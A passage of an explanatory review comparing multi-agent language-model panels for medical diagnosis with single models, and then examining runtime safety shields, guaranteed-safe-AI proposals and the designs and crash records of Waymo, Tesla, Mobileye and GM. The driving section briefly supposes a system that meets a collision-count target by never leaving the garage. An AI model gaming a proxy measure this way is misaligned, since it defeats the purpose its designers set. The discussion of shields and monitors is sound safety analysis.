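- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper alternatives and rejects expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of tests are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

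Suppose Dr. Hypothesis gives disease A a probability of 60% and disease B 40%. A $200 blood test is positive in 90% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B. A $1,500 scan is positive in 90% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B. After a positive result, the probability of A is

blood test: 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) ≈ 93%

scan: 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.32) ≈ 63%

The scan detects A just as well, but it hardly helps to tell A from B, so the panel should order the blood test.

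All five roles in MAI-DxO share one model and the same facts about the patient, so the system is closer to a checklist for one model than to a panel of specialists.

### What the orchestrator changed

Nori and colleagues compared MAI-DxO with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, working alone. The orchestrator also ran on o3.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
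| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, under a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble of several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Physicians, on 56 of the cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |

Without a budget, the orchestrator diagnosed about 10 more of the 304 cases correctly, a gain that was not statistically significant. It also cut costs by 40%. With a budget, it cut them by 69% and was still slightly more accurate than o3 alone. The ensemble's gain of 6.9 points was significant, but it saved only 8%. Compared with a single panel without a budget, each additional correct diagnosis cost

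($7,184 − $4,735) / 0.036 ≈ $68,000

in extra tests.

The savings come from spending less on medical tests. Running the model cost about $0.15 a case, so even ten times as much computation would add little more than a dollar. A hospital can ignore that, but the extra computation makes it harder to explain the ensemble's gain, as in other comparisons where the systems use unequal amounts of computation. Nori and colleagues didn't report what o3 would score if it also made several attempts and chose the best diagnosis.

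The cost comparison has a simpler problem. When o3 worked alone, its instructions were to gather enough information for a diagnosis and didn't mention money. MAI-DxO had a role devoted to saving money and a limit of three tests per turn. A fairer test would give o3 the same prices, test limit and instruction to save money, without the five roles.

In one of the paper's smaller experiments, on the 56 newest cases, MAI-DxO was 83.9% accurate whether it ordered tests in batches or one at a time. Ordering them one at a time cut the cost from $5,084 to $3,991 without additional agents, presumably because an early result can make a later test unnecessary.

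Even so, the roles may help a model question its first impression. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But this is a single example, and the developers chose it.

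### Why the physicians' 20% is a weak comparison

Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), emphasised that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The 21 physicians were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They could not consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. The researchers had good reason to forbid searching, because the answers were online, but the rule also took away tools that doctors normally use.

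The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive, and many patients in them needed several specialists. In practice, a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer succeeds by referring the patient to an oncologist, but on SDBench the same doctor has to name the cancer. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, and the best got 41% right.

The 20% figure shows that a language model has broader knowledge of rare diseases than one generalist working from memory, but it is not evidence that the model would do better than a hospital. King and Nori described the system as a research demonstration that was not approved for clinical use.

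### Would the orchestrator help a newer model?

Much stronger models have replaced o3, but no newer single-model score on SDBench appears to be public. As of mid-2025, Microsoft had not released the benchmark, so other researchers have had to build their own. *GraphDx* (2026), for example, tested MAI-DxO in a separate simulated clinic with DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3, none of which is among today's strongest models.

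The original results suggest that the gain in accuracy would shrink with stronger models. MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of various models by 11 points on average, but by only 3.3 points for o3, the best of them. The savings might last longer, because the more accurate models on SDBench tended to order more tests, and a newer model not told to economise could well do the same.

A panel might also help at the start of a case. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 cases that unfolded in stages. All the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at listing the possibilities to consider. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, reported that the models did worst at the open-ended start of a case, when they had little information.

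*MedABench* compared OpenAI models such as GPT-5 with versions that could search the web or act as agents. These additions improved information retrieval but did not consistently improve diagnosis.

When a medical agent system does beat a plain model, it may be because it asks the patient more questions rather than because it has more agents. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), an agent system diagnosed 91.3% of 254 synthetic cases correctly and GPT-5 diagnosed 86.6%. But GPT-5 averaged less than one exchange with the patient, compared with nearly 12 for the agent system. Prompting GPT-5 to ask more questions might have closed the gap.

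*MDIA* (2026) comes closer to separating the causes. On a medical benchmark from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.438, a single-agent version of the MDIA system scored 0.578 and a multi-agent version scored 0.617. The single-agent version therefore achieved nearly four-fifths of the total improvement. The comparison is rough because the two MDIA versions were different releases and their margins of error overlap.

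### Teams from different companies

Agents from different companies might make different mistakes, so a mixed team may do better than five copies of one model. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three agents acting as doctors took turns proposing diagnoses, and o4-mini supervised the discussion.

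On 498 rare-disease cases, the mixed team's first guess was right 39.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Gemini alone. The gap was larger for the top ten guesses, which included the right diagnosis 61.4% of the time for the team and 56.4% for Gemini alone. A team of three Geminis did slightly worse than one Gemini on the first guess, at 36.6%.

On 165 complex case reports, a single o4-mini got 53 right, three copies of o4-mini got 59 and the mixed team got 60, so using models from different companies added only one correct case. One Gemini got 33 right and three Geminis got 56, but much of that gain may come from the supervisor, o4-mini, which got 53 right by itself.

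Mixed teams look more promising on the hardest set of 40 rare-disease cases, where they beat the best same-company team by two to six cases, whichever of the three models was the supervisor. But Yuan and colleagues did not compare the mixed team with a simple vote among its members.

### Rare diseases and forced disagreement

Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, tested GPT-5.1, a strong general model from late 2025, on 302 cases. One call to the model scored 48.5%, with half credit for a closely related disease. A hierarchy of agents acting as a resident, a senior resident and an attending physician scored 50.0%, and a panel of agents acting as three specialists and a chairman scored 49.8%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

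A debate did much worse, at 27.3%. One agent proposed a diagnosis, a critic attacked it, the first agent defended it and a judge decided. The critic was told to find a contradiction even if the diagnosis was sound. The correct disease came up in 44% of the debates, so the judge often rejected a correct answer. MAI-DxO's Dr. Challenger also looks for contrary evidence, but it can propose a test to settle the matter, while the critic in Almasoud's debate could only argue.

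### Ophthalmology and the choice of baseline

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) built councils of four different models and tested them on 100 written eye cases. Each model answered, all four ranked the anonymous answers, and a chair wrote the final answer. A council therefore used nine calls per case, while a single model used one.

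The council of flagship models was 95.0% accurate, while its members averaged 90.8%. An AI judge rated 10.0% of the council's answers potentially harmful, compared with an average of 22.5% for the members. But a hospital using a single model would choose one of the better ones. Gemini 3 Pro matched the council's accuracy by itself, and GPT-5.2 Pro was 94% accurate and gave potentially harmful answers in 7% of cases.

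The council of faster models was 96% accurate and gave harmful answers in 16% of cases. One of its members, GPT-5.2, was 95% accurate on its own and gave harmful answers in 9% of cases. The difference in harm was statistically significant. Combining a strong model with weaker ones can evidently make its advice worse.

Whether a council of open-source models had a lower harm rate than its best member depended on the AI judge. Under one judge, the council's rate was 22% and the best member's was 28%, but under a second they were 36% and 32%. A council may still suit a hospital that cannot tell beforehand which model is best for its patients, since the council reliably beat the average member.

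### Warning signs in headache patients

*Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues, 2025) used small open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, to diagnose secondary headaches, which have an underlying cause such as bleeding or an infection. An orchestrator sent each of 90 written cases to up to seven specialist agents, each looking for one warning sign.

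The best system, a team of agents using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, had an F1 score of 0.605 (out of 1). The same model alone scored 0.542 with simple questions and 0.495 with detailed clinical guidelines. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The team found 79.6% of the warning signs and the single model with simple questions found 80.6%, so the team was no better at avoiding missed signs, the more dangerous mistake. With Llama 3.1 8B, the single model had a higher F1 score than the team.

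The guidelines lowered the F1 score of most single models, which had to apply all seven sets of criteria at once, but they helped when each agent had only one set. A program could also apply one set at a time by asking a single model seven separate questions, but Wu and colleagues did not test that. They considered even their best result insufficient for clinical use.

None of the four studies matched computation. The table compares each team with the best single-model result on the same measure.

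| Study | Models | Single model | Team | Work per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, rare diseases | Strong models of 2025 | 37.6% | 39.3% | One call against up to 13 turns |
| Almasoud | GPT-5.1 | 48.5% | 50.0% | One call against three |
| Misaghi and colleagues, flagship council | Strong models of late 2025 | 95% | 95% | One call against nine |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen, 30 billion parameters | F1 0.542 | F1 0.605 | One call against an orchestrator and up to seven specialists |

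### From simulated patients to clinics

SDBench has no healthy patients, so it cannot measure how often a system would diagnose disease in healthy people. If 1 in 1,000 patients with a common complaint had a rare cancer, and a system ordered a biopsy for every patient with the cancer and 5% of the others, it would order about 50 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer it found. Simulated patients also don't experience the pain of a biopsy or a week's wait for the result.

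Some tests come closer to practice. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes Dr. CaBot, an agent system that named the working diagnosis for 50 of 72 patients with mysterious illnesses from their referral notes alone, though doctors had already examined these patients and chosen what to write down. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), agents worked with electronic health records, and the best agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of tasks. An agent with a good average success rate may still be too inconsistent for a doctor to rely on.

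*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence came from benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert evaluations. The better-known studies of clinicians working with AI have tested single models. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Because access to a high-scoring model helped these physicians so little, a panel's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much it would help a doctor.

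A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, covered 39,849 real visits and had more encouraging results. Clinicians with a tool that checked their notes and flagged possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. However, there was no statistically significant difference in how many patients said they felt better afterwards.

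Doctors can also mislead the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) simulated this with 61 published cases, adding either an expert's comments or deliberately misleading ones. A panel of agents might not prevent this, because a wrong remark in the patient's notes would reach every agent that read them.

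## Driving and the use of explicit safety checks

A driverless car has to brake or steer within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve each decision beforehand, as a doctor can with an AI's diagnosis. Some developers instead use a second program, which researchers call a shield, to check the decisions. It compares each action that a learned system proposes with a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Driving is a useful test of shields because driverless cars, unlike most medical AI, have a long record of real use.

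### How a shield handles a proposed action

The learned system proposes an action, such as keeping the current speed. The shield predicts whether the result will satisfy the specification. If so, the shield passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise, it either substitutes a similar action that does satisfy the specification or carries out a safe fallback, such as full braking.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary truck. The learned system chooses a new action every half second, and full braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second. The distance the car needs to stop from a speed v is

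v² / (2 × 6)

which is 225 / 12 = 18.75 metres at 15 metres per second. The specification requires that the car can always stop before it reaches the truck. The shield therefore has to compare the gap with the stopping distance as they will be after the proposed action:

| Gap now | Proposed action for the next half second | Gap afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
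| 30.0 m | Keep speed | 22.5 m | 18.75 m | Passed |
| 22.5 m | Keep speed | 15.0 m | 18.75 m | Not allowed |
| 22.5 m | Brake at half strength | 15.4 m | 15.2 m | Possible repair |

At the second check, the shield can replace "keep speed" with braking at half strength, or it can brake fully and stop the car 3.75 metres short of the truck. Full braking is sure to stop the car in time because the shield allowed the previous action only if it left enough room. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the car never hits the truck, whatever the network proposes. In 2017, the driving-technology company Mobileye published a fuller set of such formulas, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which also covers moving traffic.

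The shield in this example leaves the network in control until the last safe moment. *Follow the STARs* (2025) calls this minimal interference, meaning that a shield overrides an action only if the system would otherwise be certain to violate the specification. The shield also treats the network as a black box, so engineers can replace the network without rebuilding the shield, or tighten the specification without retraining the network.

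Specifications can cover sequences of events as well as single moments. Engineers often write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule that forbids a system from choosing a certain action three times in a row. A program can build the shield from the specification. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which no action avoids a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The shield then only has to keep the system out of the marked states.

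A shield can also protect a system while it learns by trial and error. In most of the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield also improved learning. The main drawback was that someone had to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. A simple physics equation is enough for a stationary truck, but the model for a busy junction has to include what other people might do.

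### What the guarantee assumes about perception

The shield relies on a distance to the truck that a neural network estimates from sensor data. Suppose the network estimates 30 metres when the real gap is 25. The shield lets the car keep its speed, and half a second later the real gap is 17.5 metres, less than the 18.75 the car needs to stop. Even with full braking, the car hits the truck at about 4 metres per second. If the network misses the truck altogether, the shield has no distance to check and allows every action.

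The result also depends on how quickly the car can brake. On a wet road the brakes might slow it by only 4 metres per second every second, so it would need 28 metres to stop. A shield still set for a dry road would again let the car keep its speed when it was 30 metres from the truck, and this time the car would hit the truck at nearly 7 metres per second.

Perception can fail even in a system that represents objects explicitly. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. The explicit classifications did not help the car to stop, though they later helped investigators reconstruct what had gone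 wrong.

Engineers can add a safety margin. If the shield subtracts 5 metres from every reported gap, it brakes at the first check and the car stops in time even when the estimate is 5 metres too long. However, the car will also brake earlier when the estimate is right, and a car that often brakes hard for no obvious reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Marra and colleagues note that uncertain perception may require a probabilistic guarantee. For example, if the estimate is within 5 metres in 99.99% of encounters, the braking guarantee holds in at least 99.99% of them. A margin does not help if the network has learned a reasoning shortcut and reports a pedestrian as a red light.

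### How safe parts can make an unsafe car

Two safety guarantees can both be true and still not cover every hazard. Suppose engineers prove that a detector finds every object at least 50 centimetres tall, and that a planner avoids every object the detector reports. The car can still drive into a mattress 30 centimetres high. Both proofs are correct, but the planner can prevent every collision only if the detector also reports obstacles shorter than 50 centimetres.

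Safety rules can also conflict. One shield may require the car to stop behind a stationary truck, while another forbids stopping on a railway crossing. If the truck stops just beyond the crossing when the car is already on the tracks, no action satisfies both shields, though each would work alone. The open research problems listed by Marra and colleagues include establishing when guarantees about parts extend to a whole system.

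### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving whole AI systems guarantees of this kind by combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least an upper limit on the probability of a violation, in a form that other people can check. In the braking example, the world model is the physics of a moving car, and the proof shows that every approved action leaves enough room to stop.

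They argue that testing alone cannot provide this assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change. One of their examples is a car that drives a million miles safely. Other drivers could later become more aggressive around driverless cars, and the record would then no longer show that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. A million safe miles is also limited evidence of such a low failure rate, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million miles, a company would need about 3 million miles without a failure.

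Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks driving rules, so that the car can break a less important rule to satisfy a more important one. This would settle the conflict at the railway crossing. Monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still held. If they did not, perhaps because of heavy snow, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of essential rules.

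People are the hardest part of a world model to get right. The model can list everything a pedestrian might do, rather than predict exactly what she will do, and the verifier can check that the car is safe in every case. But a car at 15 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds to stop, and in that time someone moving at 2 metres per second can cover 5 metres in any direction. A car that allowed for every possibility would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. To make the car useful, developers therefore have to assume that pedestrians won't do some unlikely things, and the proof doesn't cover cases where they do.

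### Can anyone specify the world and human harm?

Critics may object that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a result proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

The guarantee can become very weak over many steps. With two checks per second, an hour's drive has 7,200 steps. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for the hour is only 49%. Raising it to 99.9999% would need a model that is wrong at most once in about 7 billion steps. Real cars may do much better than the guarantee, since a mistake in the model doesn't always cause a crash. But developers would then be relying on experience instead of the proof.

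They also reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can inspect a written assumption about braking on wet roads, whereas a network's assumptions may stay hidden in its training data. However, a proof relies on the model's assumptions even when they are wrong, and a test on a real wet road can expose the error. Proofs and road tests therefore fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both.

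They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity. But the AI's model might be inside a network that nobody can interpret, and a verifier needs a model that people can trust.

Harm is difficult to define because it has many borderline cases. Engineers can replace it with something they can measure, such as the number of collisions, but a system may minimise this number in unwanted ways, for example by never letting the car leave the garage. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these problems but answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what a system should do. They add that AI could help people write specifications, for example by finding cases where two proposed definitions of harm give different answers.

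The reply works best for narrow tasks. A driving specification can forbid collisions and limit speed without defining harm in general, and people can add rules when they discover omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that safety may be easier to define for a whole car than for its parts. No one can write down exactly which camera images show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear. A chatbot that gives marriage advice has no such clear specification, either for its parts or for the whole system.

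### Why Tesla gave up separate modules

Tesla, by contrast, removed most of its hand-written driving code. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that modules had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla now trains one network to turn camera images into driving decisions.

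When a delivery van blocks a narrow street, a self-driving car can wait or cross the centre line. A programmer writing rules for this choice would have to decide how much risk to accept to avoid a minute's delay, and the answer would depend on the view ahead, the weather and whether an ambulance was waiting behind. A network can learn such judgements from millions of examples of human driving. This example illustrates the general argument for end-to-end learning, which is that hand-written stages discard information and are slow to improve.

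But the network also learns bad habits from people. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) reports that many drivers roll slowly through stop signs, and that Tesla had to remove those examples from its training data. Tesla therefore still decides which human values the car should copy, but by choosing data instead of writing rules.

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz lead Mobileye, which competes with Tesla. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023), they use the example of a street lined with parked cars, where a child might run out. Driving slowly is safer but holds up traffic. They believe regulators should be able to see and influence how a car makes this trade-off, which is easier if the car has an explicit rule. Elluswamy's difficulty remains, because a regulator would find it just as hard to write a rule for every situation.

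### Bias and variance

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz base their main argument for a compound system on two kinds of error. Bias is the error that remains because a design is too simple to represent the right behaviour. Variance is the error that comes from learning too closely from one particular set of examples. When statisticians measure the average squared error, it splits into

error = bias² + variance

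apart from random noise that no system can predict.

Suppose the right speed past a certain school is 20 km/h, and engineers train five copies of each of two designs on different sets of examples:

| Design | Speeds chosen by the five copies | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 23, 24, 24, 24, 25 | 16 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| Flexible | 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The restricted design always drives about 4 km/h too fast, perhaps because its description of the scene has no entry for children. The flexible design is right on average, but any one copy may be far from the right speed. More training data would reduce the flexible design's variance of 18 but not the restricted design's squared bias of 16, so the flexible design is more accurate if the developer can collect enough examples.

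Mobileye's compound system uses separate parts to describe the road, other vehicles and obstacles (the "sensing state") and then to decide how to drive. Anything missing from this description adds bias. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the structure greatly reduces variance, so each part needs far less data than one large network would. They add that an end-to-end network also has bias, because it must fit on the car's computer.

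Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz doubt that data alone will be enough, mainly because of rare situations. Mobileye aims for one critical failure in 10 million hours of driving. Suppose 1,000 rare situations would each cause a car to fail, and each has a one in a billion chance of occurring in any hour. Together these situations would cause one failure per million hours, so the developer must fix 900 of them to reach the target. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would meet about one of these situations a day, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that fixing 900 would take about three years.

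Their own assumptions imply a longer wait. Each repair makes the next failure rarer, and once only 200 situations remain, the fleet meets one every five days. These waits add up to about six years, even if every repair works and causes no new faults. But the 1,000 equally rare situations are hypothetical, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit that nobody knows how such situations are really distributed, so the calculation shows only that relying on data could be too slow.

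They also describe a way to combine the two approaches, in which an end-to-end network has a second output that lists the objects in view. Tractors are rare directly in front of the car but more common beside the road. If the network has to label those as well, it learns what a tractor looks like before one blocks its way. The network can still send information straight from the cameras to the steering, so it isn't limited to what the list contains.

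### Waymo's learned objects and AI-based check

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its paper *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system with three large learned parts. The first reacts quickly and combines camera, laser and radar data into a list of objects. The second, a slower vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, this model can signal that the car should turn round if a vehicle is burning beside an open lane. The third uses both outputs to propose a path.

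Waymo trains all three parts together, end to end. The parts exchange learned numerical descriptions as well as named objects, which reduces the loss of information that Tesla wanted to avoid. Engineers can still check whether the first part has found every pedestrian. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo pointed out to an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, so it can apply to a system with several parts. Understanding AI concludes that the companies exaggerate their differences, and that Waymo's design without the fast object-finding part would closely resemble Tesla's.

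A separate validation layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* says that the layer applies hard physical limits and traffic laws. In this it resembles the shield in the braking example, but it is not simply a set of rules, because Waymo also calls it "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The physical limits may still be exact formulas, but where a learned component decides whether a path is legal or risky, the layer can make its own mistakes, and the step-by-step proof for the truck does not apply.

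Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but the network that proposes the path also produces signals used in the validation. If that network misses a cyclist, the layer may miss the cyclist too. The public descriptions do not show how much of the layer's information comes from other sources.

Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Waymo published no figures with this claim. Axios also noted that strict standards favour Waymo because its rivals have much less driverless experience.

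General Motors (GM) plans a similar compromise. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a jointly trained network that uses both learned descriptions and a readable map of the objects around the car. Guardrails then check the path against physics, the drivable area and safety margins. Pratik Agarwal, who directs this work at GM, argues that guardrails around an ordinary end-to-end network would make it safer but leave it hard to inspect. He expects the readable objects to solve that problem and reduce the data GM needs, but he reports no measurements.

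| Company | How the car gets from sensors to a path | Description of objects | Check on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network trained as a whole | Shown on the car's display | Little public detail |
| Mobileye | Separate parts joined by code | Passed to the part that decides | Calculated limits |
| Waymo | Three networks trained together | Used alongside learned descriptions | Separate layer, partly learned |
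| GM | Shared network with several outputs | Used alongside learned descriptions | Physics, drivable area and margins |

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about 3 instead of an expected 58. These are the company's own calculations, and they exclude freeways.

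A study of 56 million of these miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at junctions, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The study was peer-reviewed, but Waymo employees wrote it, so the measurement was not independent.

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's cars were in 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

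The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Waymo had to report almost any contact to the government, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or about 7.4 per million miles, a rate that would make them look worse than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would certainly have called the police in 25 cases and might have in another 39. They counted all 64. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, the reduction would have been 88%.

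The choice of comparison group matters just as much. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for unreported crashes and for the busy streets where its cars mostly drive; Teoh and colleagues did neither. Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own estimate of the human rate but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' figure. The second comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that human drivers would often not report to the police. Still, the size of the safety benefit is clearly less certain than its existence.

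There is too little data on deaths to tell whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would be in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo's cars were in none over that distance, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. A motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car and falling in front of another vehicle, according to *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

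Crash rates do not capture every failure. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A system that checks its plans against traffic laws can evidently still break one that is easy to state. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

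Other companies are much harder to judge because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a rival's crash rate. For Tesla, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cited a public website's figure of about one critical intervention every 300 miles for a 2024 version of the software. That figure is old, comes from a competitor and counts interventions rather than crashes. A driver who takes over may be preventing a crash or may only be nervous. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Tesla's driving software had run red lights or entered the wrong lane, but the investigation does not provide a crash rate either.

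### Why the record does not settle the choice of design

Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in much more than software. Waymo uses detailed maps and combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, while Tesla relies on cameras. Lidar may detect an object that a camera misses, unless something such as fog affects both, and this could prevent many crashes even without the validation layer.

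Tesla and Waymo also differ in supervision and operating areas. A Tesla owner normally has to watch the road and be ready to take over, while Waymo's cars drive with nobody behind the wheel, though remote staff can help them. Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, and in May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how they handle construction sites. A company can lower its crash rate by avoiding difficult roads, whatever software it uses.

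The comparison with people has similar problems. Human crashes include those caused by drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the results come mainly from automatic emergency braking, which many new cars with human drivers also have. Such braking may explain much of why Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did. It is less likely to explain the large reduction in crashes at junctions, where a car often has to anticipate traffic from the side.

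Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody inside can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car without passengers. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Other road users still benefit from careful driving, but the extra traffic may offset some of that benefit.

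Waymo could measure what the validation layer contributes by running the same software through the same simulated situations with the layer on and off. Suppose the car crashed 100 times without the layer and 40 times with it, and 10 of those 40 crashes happened only because the layer braked unnecessarily. The layer would then have prevented 70 crashes and caused 10. Repeating the test with fixed rules in place of the layer would show whether its learned parts help. Waymo has a simulator for such tests, but its two articles on the design report no such comparison.
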